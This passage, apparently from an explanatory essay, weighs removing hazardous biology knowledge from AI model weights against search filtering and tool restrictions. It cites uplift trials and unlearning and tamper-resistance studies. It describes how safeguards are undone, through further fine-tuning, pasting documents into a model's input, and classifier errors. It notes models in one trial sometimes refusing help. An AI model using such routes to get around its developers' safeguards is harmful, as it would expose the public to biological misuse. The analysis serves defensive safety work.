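In the task in the last row of the table, everyone received the most important scientific paper at the start, and the models gave no measurable benefit. Zhang and colleagues think that supplying the paper turned a literature search into a reading exercise. If so, much of the models' help on other tasks may have been finding the right information. However, this was only one task, and it had several problems. The models didn't have the paper and sometimes refused to help, and the researchers accidentally left a required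 part out of the participants' instructions.

Other evidence from the same study favours troubleshooting. Language models, blinded to condition, checked the answers for signs of how participants had worked. They found corrections of major errors 37 percentage points more often among participants who had used models, though the 95% interval runs from 6 to 67. They found no significant difference in how often participants did independent research. But 35% of participants rated explanations of concepts as the most useful kind of help and 25% chose finding information, while only 12% chose detecting errors. Both the participants and the language models reading their answers could easily have misjudged what helped.

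Models also help with planning. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports a result from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*: non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. In the Cambridge trial, a larger share of the group with models completed 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and that group finished the cell-growing task about six days earlier. Instructions for growing cells are easy to find online, so the models apparently saved people time on something they could have looked up. People who argue against removal overlook this when they treat information that can be found as information someone already has.

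Some know-how was hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because they could watch someone do the work.

The models' mistakes also held people back. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues re-examined the conversations and laboratory notebooks of the 77 people with models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA by comparing sequences on a computer, then join them in the laboratory. In the original analysis, 56 people had chosen correctly but only 12 of them then succeeded, which made the hands-on step look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered extra pieces and later used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and a suitable method, so the success rate at the hands-on step could have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%. Those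 29 may have been more careful than the rest, so we can't assume that better advice would have given everyone the same chance.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect that a new trial could show more uplift. If it did, part of the increase would come from better reasoning about sequences, which a filter for hazardous facts isn't designed to remove.

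Removing facts might still make a model worse at troubleshooting. Someone has to suspect what went wrong in a failed experiment before they can look up the cause, and that suspicion comes from background knowledge. A filtered model can answer a question from a passage that contains the answer, but that doesn't show whether it would notice a mistake nobody had asked about. The missing middle group would help settle this.

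Results for novices may not hold for others. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology could gain more, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, which draws on the Cambridge trial, says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. Ideally, it says, a new trial would be run every six months.

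It is also unclear how much uplift would matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial would go with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their track record is a reason for some caution, since experts and forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to complete the core tasks.

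### Knowledge without a good public source

A model can have learned things that aren't on the web, contrary to a premise of the argument against removal. Its training data can include pages that have since disappeared, and passages that no search would bring together. It can also combine fragments from thousands of documents into an answer that none of them contains. Removal protects against this kind of recall, because neither the system nor its user can easily replace what was removed.

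The evidence for this is indirect. In the protein design tests by Cai and colleagues, the model that seemed to recite from its training data did far better on one biological question than models that searched the web. Nobody has measured how often recall outperforms search for hazardous knowledge, and the advantage should shrink as agents get better at searching.

### A place to log, filter or lock

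A model that still has the knowledge can answer from its weights, so the company that runs it can inspect only the conversation. A model without the knowledge has to retrieve a document. The company can then also inspect the query and the document, log them, block the result, or restrict the source to trusted users. Chen and colleagues found that unlearning generally made their agents call tools more often on forgotten subjects, so removal does appear to shift some requests to tool calls that the company can inspect.

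The company still has to use that opportunity. If it connects the model to an open search engine and nobody checks the results, the log will only help investigators afterwards. Users can also find a document elsewhere and paste it in, though they have to know what to look for.

### Published weights and further training

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor how the model is used, so any protection has to be in the weights. Researchers had undone most earlier safeguards with at most a few hundred steps of further training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on two passes through 24,453 documents about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models still knew much less about the subject than an unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that filtering withstood more than ten times as much further training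 as the best safeguards added after a model's original training.

Harmless training can also undo a safeguard. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models' hazardous knowledge didn't increase. This matters to companies that publish weights, because many customers fine-tune a model on their own documents without meaning any harm.

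O'Brien and colleagues doubt that 10,000 steps is a lot in absolute terms, because anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. Their own runs took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They think the real obstacle may be getting good training text, and note that the WMDP collections and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Text that is dangerous in itself should be harder to assemble than this fairly harmless stand-in. But they say nobody understands how the effort of collecting such text relates to how well a model learns from it.

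If the text is public, someone who has collected the right papers has little reason to retrain the model on them, because putting them in its input takes seconds and works on filtered models. Resistance to retraining is most useful when the knowledge is spread across so many documents that a few wouldn't be enough. Someone would then have to gather a large collection before training on it.

The result may not apply to every model. The filtered models weren't competitive with other open models of their size. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that testing can only show the minimum that a determined person could recover. Genome models seem to relearn filtered material more easily.

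Filtering may also work only for some kinds of capability. O'Brien and colleagues found that another group's models, trained on data filtered for toxic text, didn't consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering works better for precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents, than for general tendencies such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. If they are right, planning and general troubleshooting would be hard to filter out too, because a model can learn these skills from almost any subject.

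### Arguments from inability

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. It can rely on safeguards that stop misuse, or on the claim that the system couldn't do the harmful thing even if it tried. Removal can support the second approach, which researchers call an inability argument.

A low score on the forget set is weak evidence that a capability has been removed, because a model that only suppresses its knowledge gets the same score. O'Brien and colleagues cite several earlier papers arguing that resistance to many kinds of tampering is much better evidence. If changes to the weights and activations can't bring the capability back, the model probably lacks the internal mechanisms for it. O'Brien and colleagues consider this useful even for a company that never releases its weights, since its input filters will sometimes fail. For published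 models, they describe filtering and circuit breaking as useful but breakable.

For a composite system, the argument also requires the developer to show that nothing inside the access boundary can supply what the model lacks, and that the boundary will hold. A system with open web search fails the first condition for anything a search can find. Its developer could argue instead that the system adds little to what users can already do, which is the claim in O'Brien and colleagues' footnote. Tampering tests can't support that claim because it concerns what people can do with the system. Supporting it requires trials like the one in Cambridge, with current models and the tools that users will have.

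### The costs of removal

Hazardous biology overlaps with the study of vaccines and medicines, so removal also takes out knowledge that legitimate scientists could use. O'Brien and colleagues chose to filter out too much text rather than too little. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities, but warn that removing so much text could change a model in ways that standard tests don't reveal.

Their own tests would have missed some of the most likely damage. They tested general knowledge with 53 of the 57 subjects in the MMLU benchmark, and harmless biology with two more, high-school and college biology. They left out virology and medical genomics because these overlap too much with the hazardous questions, but those are the subjects in which a doctor or vaccine researcher would be most likely to notice a difference.

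A search tool weakens removal as a safeguard, but it can also reduce this drawback by letting a scientist supply the missing papers. The scientist has to know which papers to supply, however, and the model may still overlook connections it would have made without the removal.

Some researchers have considered replacing knowledge with falsehoods. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers may deter misuse better than refusals, because people who are refused know to try another way. In their study, 89.6% of participants with access to models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. But O'Brien and colleagues tried training models on falsified biology texts and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. The models' scores on the hazardous questions often went up. Wrong answers would also waste honest users' time, as they did in Cambridge.

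The remaining drawback is false assurance. A company that sees a low score might decide that it no longer needs to monitor searches or restrict a specialist tool. If the missing knowledge is easy to find, the system would be less safe than it was with an intact model and those safeguards in place. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that agent software can make a system more capable than its model and can enable help that the model alone would withhold. A low score for the model is therefore a poor reason to relax other safeguards.

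### Search filters and tool limits

Developers can also filter what a search tool returns, or take the tool away. Neither measure covers the same routes as removal.

| Route to the information | Removal from the weights | Filtering search results | Restricting tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model recalls it | Blocks it, if removal is thorough | No effect | No effect |
| The system finds it on the web | No effect, unless the model can't use the text | Blocks what the filter recognises | Blocks it |
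| The user pastes it in | No effect, unless the model can't use the text | No effect | No effect |
| A specialist model or program works it out | Helps only if the language model needs the missing knowledge to run it | No effect | Blocks it |
| Someone retrains published weights | Slows it, if the developer filtered the training data | No effect | No effect |
| The person finds it without the system | No effect | No effect | No effect |

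Result filtering and removal complement each other, because blocking a page in search achieves little if the model can recite it, and vice versa. A filter is easier to adjust than removal. If it blocks too many harmless papers, the company can change it the same day, whereas a developer who filtered too much training data has to train again. But the filter has to recognise hazardous text in every language and wording, and it could miss pages that are hazardous only in combination.

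Removing the search tool needs no such judgement, but it also takes away a lot of harmless help. A company could limit the tool to chosen sites, or switch it off only for sensitive requests. Switching it off selectively depends on a classifier to recognise those requests, which makes the same errors as the classifiers that route requests to a weaker model.

Search filters and tool limits work only where the developer runs the system. A developer that publishes a model's weights can rely only on changes to those weights. The model could still use a paper that its user has already found, unless the changes impaired its ability to understand what it reads.
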